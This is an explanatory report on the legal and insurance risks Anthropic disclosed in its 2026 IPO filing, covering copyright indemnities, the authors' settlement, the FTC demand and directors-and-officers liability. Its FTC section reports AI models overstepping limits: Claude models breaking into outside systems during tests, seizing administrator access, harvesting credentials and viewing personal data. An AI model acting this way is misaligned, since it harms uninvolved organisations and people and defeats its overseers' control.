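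Suppose Northgate, the fictional software company, now licenses an AI model on terms like Anthropic's to 400 businesses that each pay $1 million a year. A court rules that the model's output copies protected articles from a large archive, and the archive's owner starts suing Northgate's customers. Each suit costs $500,000 to defend and ends in a $2 million judgment, so Northgate owes $2.5 million for each customer sued.

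Northgate still has its $5 million retention and its $50 million tower. The calculation makes the generous assumption that the policies cover indemnities and that defence costs count towards the limits. Insurers usually treat claims with a common cause as a single claim, so Northgate pays one retention and can use the tower once. The table shows the results in millions of dollars. The last column shows what Northgate would pay if it had capped each indemnity at a year's fees.

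| Customers sued | Northgate owes | Insurers pay | Northgate pays, uncapped | Northgate pays, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 22 | 55 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 250 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| 400 | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 350 |

The twenty-second suit exhausts the insurance tower. If all 400 customers face suits, the insurers pay 5 percent of the cost, and Northgate's share is more than two years of its revenue from the model. If the claims were treated separately, each would fall below the $5 million retention and the insurers would pay nothing.

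Even with caps, Northgate's promises could cost $400 million, eight times the tower, but it could have calculated that maximum from its sales figures and tried to buy cover for it. Without caps, it can't calculate a maximum, because the cost depends on what customers do with the output. American copyright law adds to the uncertainty by allowing statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of financial loss, for each work an infringer copies. If 400 customers independently copy the same article, its owner could in principle seek 400 awards.

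Anthropic's indemnity can also outlast its insurance. Liability insurers typically sell cover a year at a time, and after a bad ruling they can raise the price, add an exclusion or decline to renew. The indemnity survives the end of the customer's contract. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, but not retroactively, so a new cap would not limit claims over earlier use. Adding customers does not spread the risk either, because claims with a shared cause arrive together.

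The example is deliberately severe. Customers who were not parties to the first case could contest the ruling, and some would win. Copyright owners have mostly sued AI developers, which have more money and are easier to find than their customers. A developer that controls the defence could negotiate one settlement for everyone. A wave of suits against customers therefore seems unlikely, but these factors do not limit its cost if it happens.

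Anthropic tells investors that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how some copyright doctrines apply to AI training, according to *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026). A single appeals court decision could settle the question for many pending cases.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

In the best-known copyright case against Anthropic, authors sued the company directly, so no indemnity was involved. The case still shows how quickly a claim can grow when one act affects many copyright owners, and it tested Anthropic's insurance.

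The novelist Andrea Bartz and the authors Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in San Francisco in 2024 over its use of pirated copies of their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training a model on copyrighted books was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He also approved of Anthropic's practice of buying printed books and scanning them. But he held that fair use did not excuse Anthropic's downloading of millions of books from pirate websites to build a permanent library.

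The next month Alsup certified a class action, which let the three authors sue on behalf of other owners whose books were in two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The list of books eventually came to about 482,000. Statutory damages run from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If Anthropic lost on every book, it faced damages of about $362 million to $14.5 billion, or up to about $72 billion if the infringement was wilful. Its lawyers told the court that the damages were "potentially business-threatening", according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*.

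The parties settled before trial. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a statement by one of the authors' law firms, gives the terms announced on 5 September 2025. Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, which is roughly four times the statutory minimum and 2 percent of the maximum. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*, the law professor Deven Desai said that books cost about $20 on average and that Anthropic "should've just bought them." At that price, one copy of each book would have cost less than $10 million in total.

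Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025 and later retired. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. By then, authors and publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The $3,000 is the amount before deductions such as fees for the authors' lawyers. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* puts those fees at roughly $101.5 million, or about $210 per book.

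As of November 2026, the first payments were expected to go out in the week of 23 November, according to the official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. They would cover about 70 percent of each award, and the rest would follow once Anthropic makes its final payment into the fund. If that percentage reflects the share Anthropic has paid into the fund so far, the company still owes around $450 million.

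Despite its size, the settlement removed only part of the legal risk. It resolved claims over past copying, but the authors did not give up claims over what Claude produces, so Anthropic's promise to defend customers against such claims still matters. The settlement also ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's ruling on training, which does not bind other judges. Two days after that ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same district, ruled for Meta in a similar case but wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would often be illegal.

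Other claimants can also cite the settlement amount. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025), expected that the deal could become a benchmark for other AI lawsuits and licensing negotiations. Music publishers and Reddit had separate suits against Anthropic over training data when the authors settled.

### Why insurance did not pay the whole settlement

According to Sellers, Anthropic's insurance "didn't fully pay for" the settlement, which suggests that insurers paid part of it. Press coverage doesn't give the amount they paid or the reason for the shortfall. Semafor reported in October 2025 that some of the money would come from Anthropic's own funds.

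The simplest explanation is that Anthropic's coverage limits were too low. Insurance of $300 million, the amount OpenAI reportedly has, would have covered a fifth of the settlement if it paid in full, leaving Anthropic to pay the other $1.2 billion.

Exclusions may also have reduced the payment. Standard general liability policies exclude most copyright claims unless they concern advertising, so a company needs specialist media or technology cover for them. California's Insurance Code also bars insurers from paying for losses that a policyholder causes wilfully, and Anthropic had downloaded the books on purpose. Anthropic could have argued that it believed the copying was lawful. Insurers and policyholders often resolve such disputes with a partial payment, which would fit Sellers's report as well as a low limit does. Newer AI-specific exclusions are a less likely cause, because most came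 into use after the authors sued in 2024.

The shortfall did not reduce what the authors received, because Anthropic could afford the difference. It had raised $32 billion by October 2025, about 21 times the settlement. By the third quarter of 2026, $1.5 billion was about eight days of revenue. The same settlement could have bankrupted a smaller developer with the same insurance.

### The Pentagon dispute and customers' demands

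According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra contractual protections.

The dispute is over whether the military may use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which Anthropic refused to allow. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

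Nolan does not say which protections customters might want, but the standard terms offer them little protection if Anthropic stops supplying them. Anthropic can end a contract immediately, or suspend access, if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from supplying the customer, and it accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes. A defence contractor that had built its software around Claude would have to find a replacement at its own expense.

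Such a customer might ask for advance notice, a refund, help moving to another model or an indemnity against the cost of switching, all of which would add to Anthropic's obligations. An indemnity for switching costs would have the same weakness as Northgate's copyright promise, because one government order could trigger it for many customers at once. Insurers would have little reason to cover it, since the loss would depend partly on Anthropic's own decisions about military use.

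### Whether an uncapped indemnity makes sense

The argument for the copyright indemnity is that Anthropic chose the training data, knows where it came from and can license or remove it, while customers cannot inspect it. Legal economists generally favour placing a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, which here is the developer. The exclusions follow the same reasoning, since customers control their own inputs and how they use the output.

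An uncapped indemnity also gives Anthropic a stronger reason to obtain its data lawfully. If its liability stopped at a year's fees, customers would bear the rest of any loss from its choice of data. It can also cost less for one experienced legal team to handle an issue common to many cases than for hundreds of customers to hire separate lawyers.

The commercial benefit of the indemnity is harder to measure. A cautious legal department may refuse to approve a product without one, and competitors were already offering one in 2023. But if every large developer offers the same indemnity, it no longer draws customers from rivals, and developers have to offer it just to compete. No public figures show how many sales it has won for Anthropic or how much Anthropic has paid in claims.

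But the developer also takes on a concentrated risk that would otherwise be spread over thousands of customers, each with its own insurance. Investors may find little warning of this risk in the accounts, because American accounting rules generally require a company to record a liability for a lawsuit only once a loss is probable and it can estimate the amount, which is seldom possible before anyone has sued.

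An uncapped indemnity protects customers only to the extent that the developer can pay, and Anthropic's finances are strong. The $131 billion it held in October 2026 would cover claims of $2.5 million each against more than 50,000 customers.

The copyright indemnity looks like a reasonable risk for Anthropic if it keeps its cash and courts do not turn decisively against AI training. Capping the indemnity at more than a year's fees, perhaps ten times that amount, would protect most customers almost as well as an uncapped one and give insurers a maximum loss to price. But it would still leave the largest losses with customers who had no say in how Anthropic trained its models.

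## The Federal Trade Commission demand

Twelve days before Anthropic published its S-1, the Federal Trade Commission sent the company a civil investigative demand for documents. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to redesign its models. Insurance may pay some of the legal bills but is unlikely to pay for redesigning a model.

### How the investigation unfolded

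The FTC began the investigation in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The public learned of it on 30 September, when the New York Post reported it and an FTC official confirmed the report. Ruberry (2026) noted in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that technology leaders had signed an accord on self-regulation at the White House one day earlier.

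On Wednesday 14 October the FTC sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026) broke the news the next morning in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, citing an unnamed person familiar with the investigation. Each demand was more than 50 pages long. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News but declined to comment further. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC".

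On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its S-1, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An agency spokesperson confirmed this to Curi (2026) for *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them. No complaint or settlement appears to have become public by early December.

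The FTC also planned to seek information from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. METR is more likely to be a witness than a target, because the FTC's consumer-protection powers mostly do not reach genuine nonprofits, although the agency can demand documents from them. According to *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026), METR had helped OpenAI investigate a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic had hired METR to review incidents involving Claude.

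### What the FTC wants to know

Curi's source said that the FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic similarly described the demand in its S-1 as a request for material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. Neither account identifies conduct that the FTC believes was illegal.

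Deutscher lists several possible subjects, but some concern only OpenAI. For example, OpenAI's agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on other websites at least 53 times, and the company had launched features that answer questions about users' medical records. The most obvious subject for Anthropic is the set of incidents in which four of its models got into outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

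Those sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours. They happened because an error in a test with an outside partner had left the models connected to the internet. Almazora describes one case in which an early model kept working on an impossible task. The model found a stored password and used it to take administrator control of another organisation's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and had found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight. It also suspended some of its cybersecurity tests.

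Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", with separate legal tests for "unfair" and "deceptive". A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something that matters to their choices.

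Unfairness may be hard to prove from Anthropic's known incidents. The victims could hardly have avoided a break-in by someone else's model, but the FTC would also have to show substantial injury to consumers, and the victims were mostly organisations rather than people who had bought Claude. Deception may be easier to prove because the FTC does not need to show that anyone suffered a loss. It could compare what Anthropic told customers about its safeguards with what its staff knew. That would explain why the FTC has also asked for marketing materials in an investigation of security incidents, although it has not given this reason.

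### Consumer protection or disproportionate scrutiny

Anthropic warned investors that its policy positions could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It listed the FTC inquiry among its open disputes with Washington and said it might face enforcement that similar rivals would not, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The S-1 does not name President Trump, who had attacked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, online in September.

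Curi wrote that the focus on Anthropic "appears to confirm" the company's warning. The timing offers some support for this. The FTC usually keeps investigations private, but on the day Anthropic presented itself to investors, the FTC confirmed that it had demanded testimony from the company's executives. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force. Days before the first demands, that group announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately, in response to what Curi reports as Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, which makes it harder to treat the agency's decisions as independent of the White House.

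The August ruling for Anthropic in its Pentagon dispute also supports the warning somewhat, because the court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. But Anthropic lost a parallel case on appeal the next month, and neither case concerned the FTC.

Good evidence also supports the consumer-protection reading. Anthropic itself disclosed the incidents. OpenAI received a demand of about the same length on the same day. A group of state attorneys general, who do not answer to the president, also sued OpenAI that day for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot. In September 2025, the FTC had ordered seven companies, not including Anthropic, to provide information about companion chatbots.

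According to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026), the FTC opened the investigation before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, so that incident did not cause it. Trump's September post probably did not cause it either, since the FTC had started in the summer. But his administration's dispute with Anthropic over military use goes back to at least February and could have influenced the decision to investigate.

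The testimony demands are weaker evidence than they first appear. According to Curi, the FTC was already planning by 15 October to question top AI executives, so the plan was not a response to the S-1. Political warnings are also common in prospectuses. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies, especially government contractors, routinely warn that policy changes could hurt them.

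Consumer protection is the better-supported explanation for why the FTC opened an investigation of the industry. It is still unclear whether the agency is treating Anthropic more harshly than its rivals. Comparing the demands sent to the two companies, and the number of executives from each who must testify, would help answer that more than the coincidence of dates does. The incidents would be real even if the FTC had a political motive, and an investigation with a sound basis could still single out one company.

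### How a company can contest a demand

A company that receives a civil investigative demand must first meet FTC staff to discuss its objections, normally within 14 days. Most disputes end there, with staff agreeing to narrow a request or extend a deadline. Otherwise, the company can petition the commission to limit or cancel the demand, usually within 20 days of receiving it. The commissioners rarely grant these petitions because their own agency issued the demand.

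The FTC publishes these petitions, with confidential parts removed. Unless staff extended the deadline, Anthropic would have had to file one by about 3 November, a week before its roadshow. A petition would have given investors a public account of a dispute that Anthropic had described only briefly in the S-1.

If a company ignores a demand, the FTC cannot fine it and must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The company is in contempt only if it disobeys the court's order. Under a standard dating to *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), judges generally enforce a demand if the subject is within the agency's authority, the request is reasonably definite and the information is relevant.

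A claim of retaliation is harder for the FTC to defeat. In August 2025 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, after finding that the agency had probably issued it to punish protected speech. The FTC appealed. Anthropic could make a similar argument, but a judge would more easily see an ordinary reason for a demand to a company whose product broke into other people's computers than for one to a publisher that had criticised the president's allies.

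### What the FTC can order, and when it can collect money

The FTC may close an investigation without announcing a result. In 2023 it sent OpenAI a 20-page demand about data security and false statements by ChatGPT, and two years later it had not brought a public case. If the FTC finds a violation, it usually negotiates a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts binding conditions without admitting wrongdoing. If the two sides cannot agree, the FTC can bring a case before its own administrative judge or sue in federal court.

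Consent orders often last 20 years and can require changes to a product. In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum settled a case over its use of customers' pictures to develop facial recognition, and had to delete the models it had trained on them. Deleting a large language model would cost far more, since the developer would have to train a replacement. The FTC could instead require stronger safeguards, limits on what an agent may do, or outside security assessments.

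The FTC has much less power to make a company pay for a first offence. For decades the agency used Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows injunctions, to recover money for consumers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the section does not authorise monetary awards, and overturned one of $1.27 billion against a payday-lending business.

The FTC can still recover money for consumers under Section 19. If a company breaks one of the agency's specific consumer-protection rules, the FTC can sue for refunds directly. Otherwise, it must first win an administrative order and then prove in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That can take years. No specific FTC rule covers a model that escapes from a test, so the slower method would probably apply to Anthropic's known incidents.

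Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites an ABC News report that FTC investigations can result in civil penalties. A first violation of Section 5 alone generally does not lead to these penalties. The FTC must show that a company broke a specific rule or an existing order, or that the company knew the agency had already condemned the same practice in a litigated case. The maximum is more than $50,000 per violation, so the total could be large if each affected customer counts as a separate violation.

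A consent order therefore makes later mistakes much more expensive. Facebook signed one over privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken the order. That is about 27 days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic could afford such a penalty, but an order's conditions might cost it more if they delayed its models. Anthropic had already postponed training its next model for over a month to improve security, and Almazora reports that the company warned similar pauses could delay revenue and let competitors pull ahead.

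### Which costs insurance may cover

The wording of Anthropic's insurance policies is not public, so the table shows how insurers commonly treat each cost when a listed company is investigated, though individual policies vary.

| Cost | Common treatment |
|---|---|
| Lawyers for an executive who must testify | Often covered by directors-and-officers (D&O) insurance |
| The company's own cost of answering the demand | Often excluded, or covered only in narrow circumstances |
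| Refunds to consumers | Disputed, and dependent on what the payment represents |
| Civil penalties | Usually excluded, and uninsurable in some states |
| Redesigning a model or paying for security assessments | Seldom covered |

The first two costs can come from the same investigation. D&O insurance primarily protects individuals, so a policy may pay for a lawyer to prepare an executive for questioning but exclude the much larger cost of searching the company's files. Answering a 50-page demand can mean reviewing millions of emails and internal messages.

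Even a policy that covers investigations of the company may require a "claim" alleging a "wrongful act", and a civil investigative demand may seek information without alleging one. In *MusclePharm v. Liberty Insurance Underwriters* (2017), a federal appeals court held that an insurer did not have to reimburse a sports-nutrition company for about $3 million spent responding to a Securities and Exchange Commission investigation. The subpoenas showed that the agency was looking for violations but did not allege any. Courts have sometimes sided with policyholders when the policy was broader.

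Insurance can sometimes cover a settlement payment even if it is labelled a penalty. In 2021 New York's highest court ruled that $140 million that the investment bank Bear Stearns had paid to the Securities and Exchange Commission was not a penalty excluded from insurance coverage, because the sum reflected investors' losses and the bank's clients' gains. Anthropic could make a similar argument if it paid refunds to customers. However, California law bars insurers from covering penalties or restitution in cases that state or local prosecutors bring under its unfair-competition statute, which would matter if the state followed the FTC with its own lawsuit.

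Cyber insurance may also help with the privacy part of the investigation. Many cyber policies pay for lawyers in regulatory proceedings after a data breach, and some pay fines where the law allows it, often with a lower limit than the rest of the policy. But these policies generally cover breaches of the policyholder's own systems or data. An insurer could argue that a break-in by Anthropic's model at another organisation falls outside that coverage.

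Which of Anthropic's policies apply may depend on when the FTC made its demands. D&O and cyber policies usually cover claims made during the policy period, and the FTC sent both sets of demands before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. D&O policies for private companies often protect the company itself more broadly than those for listed companies, so Anthropic may have had better cover in October than a month later. If it notified its insurers promptly, they might treat any later FTC lawsuit as part of the same claim. A policy bought for the listing would probably exclude an investigation already under way, so the FTC case could use up the limits of Anthropic's private-company policies without drawing on the new ones.

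## Directors-and-officers insurance and the risk of shareholder suits

People who bought Anthropic's shares in the offering can sue the company and its leaders if the S-1 misled them about something material. Directors-and-officers (D&O) insurance covers part of that risk. Sellers reports that the filing disclosed rising D&O costs, but Anthropic's premium, limits and retention do not appear to be public.

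### A common warning in an unusual offering

Technology companies have included a similar warning in their prospectuses for more than a decade. They usually say that they expect going public to make D&O insurance more expensive, that they may have to accept less coverage, and that this could make directors harder to recruit. Companies include the warning whether insurance prices are rising or falling, so it is weak evidence that insurers consider Anthropic unusually risky.

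The warning is usually correct, though, because a listed company faces suits that a private one rarely does. A private company has relatively few shareholders, many of whom negotiated their own terms. After a listing, thousands of investors own the shares, they can measure their losses from the public share price, and one law firm can represent all of them in a class action.

Some companies bear the risk themselves instead of buying more insurance. Intelligent Insurer's *Flying naked* (2026) interprets SpaceX's IPO documents as showing that the company is underinsured and ready to pay losses itself, which it calls a tradition at Elon Musk's companies. Tesla, which Musk also runs, let its D&O policy lapse in 2019 because it thought the quotes were too high, and Musk personally promised to protect the directors for a year instead.

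Anthropic's warning stands out mainly because of the company's structure and spending. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected Anthropic to become the most valuable public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to consider more than profit. It also expected the company to spend its first listed years asking investors for patience while it used up billions of dollars. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that, according to the filing, voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers. Shareholders who cannot vote out a board can only sell their shares or sue.

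### The three parts of the cover

A D&O policy for a listed company normally has three parts, which insurers call sides.

| Part | Who receives the money | When it pays | Usual retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side A | A director or officer | The company cannot or does not indemnify that person | None |
| Side B | The company | The company has indemnified a director or officer | Yes |
| Side C | The company | Investors bring a securities claim against the company itself | Yes |

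A bankrupt company cannot indemnify its directors, so they depend on Side A coverage. Directors of a solvent company may also need it. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets a company pay a director's legal costs in such a suit but generally not a settlement or judgment, because the company would be paying itself. The SEC also considers it against public policy for a company to indemnify directors for liability under the Securities Act of 1933, although it does not object to insurance against that liability.

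The three parts of a D&O policy usually share one limit, so a claim against the company can use up the directors' protection. Suppose Northgate, the fictional software company, is now listed and has $100 million of D&O coverage above a $10 million retention. It settles a shareholder class action for $120 million. Northgate pays the first $10 million, the insurers pay the next $100 million, and Northgate pays the last $10 million. A derivative suit over the same events then settles for $30 million. Northgate is not allowed to pay this for its directors, and no coverage is left. Many listed companies therefore buy extra Side A policies that do not cover the company's own losses.

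Anthropic could pay very large claims out of its own funds, so it needs Sides B and C less than most companies do. Its directors still need Side A, because the company's money can't protect them if the law forbids the company to cover their losses.

D&O insurance would usually not have covered the authors' copyright claims. Abrams (2025), in a guest article for the blog The D&O Diary, notes that D&O policies often exclude intellectual property disputes. But the exclusion might not apply if a copyright judgment caused the share price to collapse and investors sued over what Anthropic had told them about the case. That would be a securities claim, which policies for listed companies often exempt from the exclusion.

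### What investors must prove under Section 11

If the S-1 contains a material misstatement or omission, investors can sue Anthropic, the executives who signed the document, everyone who was a director when it became effective, and experts such as auditors for the parts they certified. They can also sue the investment banks that underwrote the offering, which means buying the shares and reselling them to the public. Anthropic named 22 underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

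The company has almost no defence if the misstatement is material. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court called an issuer's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Anthropic could defend itself by showing that a particular buyer knew the truth, that the buyer sued too late, or that something else caused the loss, but not by showing that its staff had been careful.

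Section 11 suits are easier to win than most other securities suits, which rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general anti-fraud rule. The D&O Diary's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing and the Expanding Use of Litigation Deterrence Provisions* (2026) explains that investors suing under Section 11 generally do not have to prove scienter (an intent to deceive or something close to it) or that they relied on the false statement. Judges therefore dismiss fewer of these suits early, and they cost more to defend and settle. This does not settle whether Anthropic's long list of risk factors would protect it.

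Directors and banks have a due diligence defence. For most of the S-1, they must show that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe it was true. For parts that an expert certified, such as audited accounts, they need only show that they had no reasonable grounds to doubt them. In *Escott v. BarChris Construction* (1968), a federal court rejected the defence of two outside directors who had joined the board about a month before the offering and relied on what colleagues told them.

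Outside directors almost never pay investors out of their own pockets, but some have. The telecommunications company WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 after an accounting fraud, and investors who had bought its bonds sued under Section 11. A dozen former outside directors paid about $25 million of their own money to settle. The banks that sold the bonds paid most of the roughly $6 billion that investors recovered.

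Companies normally promise to indemnify the banks in an offering against claims over misstatements in the prospectus. If Anthropic made the usual promise, it could owe the banks' legal costs as well as its own. Courts have sometimes refused to enforce such promises, especially when the bank was at fault.

### Deadlines and tracing

Investors must sue within one year of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the misstatement, and no later than three years after the offering. For Anthropic, the final deadline is in November 2029. Under *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. ANZ Securities* (2017), a pending class action does not extend the three-year limit for a class member who later wants to sue individually.

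Investors will also have to prove reliance if they buy shares after the company has published earnings covering at least 12 months from the date its S-1 took effect. Anthropic's annual results for 2027, due in early 2028, would probably meet the 12-month requirement.

Buyers must also show that their own shares came from the offering, a requirement called tracing. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), Fiyyaz Pirani had bought shares of the messaging company Slack on its first day of trading and later bought more. Slack had used a direct listing, in which existing holders sell straight to the public, so 118 million registered shares and 165 million unregistered ones could trade from the start. Pirani could not show which kind he had bought. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 11 covers only shares traceable to the allegedly misleading registration statement.

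In a conventional IPO, existing holders usually agree not to sell for some months. If the offered shares are the only ones trading, every buyer can trace their shares to the offering. Once other holders start selling, modern share records do not show which seller's shares reached which buyer, and a high probability that a buyer's shares came from the offering may not be enough. In *Krim v. pcOrder.com* (2005), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by an investor who had bought when about 99.85 percent of the shares in the market came from the offering.

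Anthropic has a large supply of unregistered shares that could mix with those sold in the IPO. Alongside the IPO, it privately sold about 313 million Class N shares to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies for $26.0 billion, at the IPO price of $83 each. These buyers cannot sue under Section 11 over those shares because Anthropic did not register the sale. Anthropic states in the S-1 that Class N shares, which carry no votes, generally convert to ordinary Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. After conversion, they look the same as shares from the IPO. Investors who bought directly from the banks in the IPO could still easily trace their shares to the offering, at least those they kept in the same account.

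### The most that investors could recover

Anthropic and its selling shareholders sold 1.127 billion Class A shares in the IPO, including 147 million that the banks bought under an option. At $83 each, that comes to about $93.5 billion.

An investor's damages start from the price paid, or from the offer price if that is lower. If the investor still owns the shares, the court subtracts their value on the day the suit is filed. If the investor sold them before then, it subtracts the sale price instead. Selling after the suit is filed can reduce the damages but not increase them. The table gives the maximum damages if the price falls steadily below $83 and all the shares are traceable.

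| Share value when investors sue | Maximum damages per share | Maximum for all 1.127 billion shares |
|---|---|---|
| $83 or more | $0 | $0 |
| $73 | $10 | $11.3 billion |
| $41.50 | $41.50 | $46.8 billion |
| $0 | $83 | $93.5 billion |

These are upper bounds, and the last row would require the shares to become worthless solely because of misstatements in the S-1. An actual award would almost certainly be much smaller.

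The offer price also limits what later buyers can recover under Section 11. According to InsiderPrint's *Anthropic Goes Public. Now Its Safety Promise Goes on Trial* (2026), the shares first traded at $111.50. Someone who bought at that price and still held the shares at $73 would have lost $38.50 on each but could recover at most $10. If the price fell only to $90, the same investor would have lost $21.50 a share and could recover nothing under Section 11. No investor would have Section 11 damages unless the shares fell by more than a quarter from their first trade.

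Such buyers could sue under Rule 10b-5 for the rest of their loss if they could prove scienter. The offer price does not cap those claims, and they can include shares never sold in the offering, so the theoretical total could exceed $93.5 billion. D&O insurers have to consider both kinds of suit, which investors often bring at the same time.

Section 11 requires defendants to prove how much of a fall in the share price had causes other than the misstatements. Suppose the shares drop to $73, investors can trace 60 percent of them to the offering, and Anthropic proves that half the fall came from a general decline in technology shares. The maximum damages would drop from $11.3 billion to about $3.4 billion. Investors typically recover less than a tenth of the damages given by a simple calculation when they settle Section 11 claims, so a settlement might cost $340 million or less.

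### Settlements and the size of a tower

Most securities class actions settle for far less than even that. In 2024 the median US settlement was about $14 million and the average was about $42 million. Suits over large IPOs are a better comparison, and the table shows the results of three, scaled to the size of Anthropic's offering.

| IPO | Amount raised | Settlement | Settlement as a share of the amount raised | Same share of Anthropic's $93.5 billion |
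|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2012 | $16.0 billion | $35 million | 0.2% | $0.2 billion |
| Uber, 2019 | $8.1 billion | $200 million | 2.5% | $2.3 billion |
| Rivian, 2021 | $13.7 billion | $250 million | 1.8% | $1.7 billion |

The range is wide, although all three companies' shares fell well below the offer price. Facebook's shares lost more than half their value within four months, yet its settlement was the smallest. The comparison leaves out companies that nobody sued and those that won a dismissal. Settlements tend to recover a smaller fraction of the damages in larger cases, so the figures for Uber and Rivian probably overstate what a similar case would cost Anthropic.

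The Rivian settlement also exceeded what the company's insurers would pay. Investors said the electric-vehicle maker had hidden how far its prices fell short of its costs. Rivian said that D&O insurance would cover $67 million and that it would pay the other $183 million in cash.

Very large companies can buy D&O towers of several hundred million dollars, but they seldom disclose them. Volkswagen reportedly had about €500 million of cover when it made claims over its diesel-emissions scandal, and the largest towers available in 2026 may be somewhat bigger. A $500 million tower would cover less than a third of a $1.7 billion settlement and about 4 percent of the $11.3 billion maximum for a $10 fall in the share price.

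Insurers may also dispute whether they must pay the company's share of a settlement. Some courts have held that a company settling a Section 11 claim is returning money it should never have received, so it has no loss to insure. Many listed companies negotiate policy wording in which the insurer agrees not to make that argument.

Anthropic could afford any of these settlements, but its shareholders would bear the uninsured part. They would include investors who bought after the misstatement came to light, as well as claimants who still held their shares and would therefore fund part of their own settlement.

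### Directors' duties in a public benefit corporation

The directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

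Delaware law makes it hard for a shareholder to win a suit over that balance. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. If Anthropic delayed a profitable model to improve its safety, a shareholder who wanted the revenue would probably lose. The same standard would protect the board against a shareholder who thought it had released the model too early. People outside the company cannot sue over the balance, even if Anthropic's models harm them.

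But relatively small shareholders can bring such a suit. In a listed public benefit corporation, those who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, the $2 million threshold is about 24,100 shares, which a single wealthy investor could own. SpaceX, a Texas corporation, allows derivative claims only from holders of at least 3 percent of its shares.

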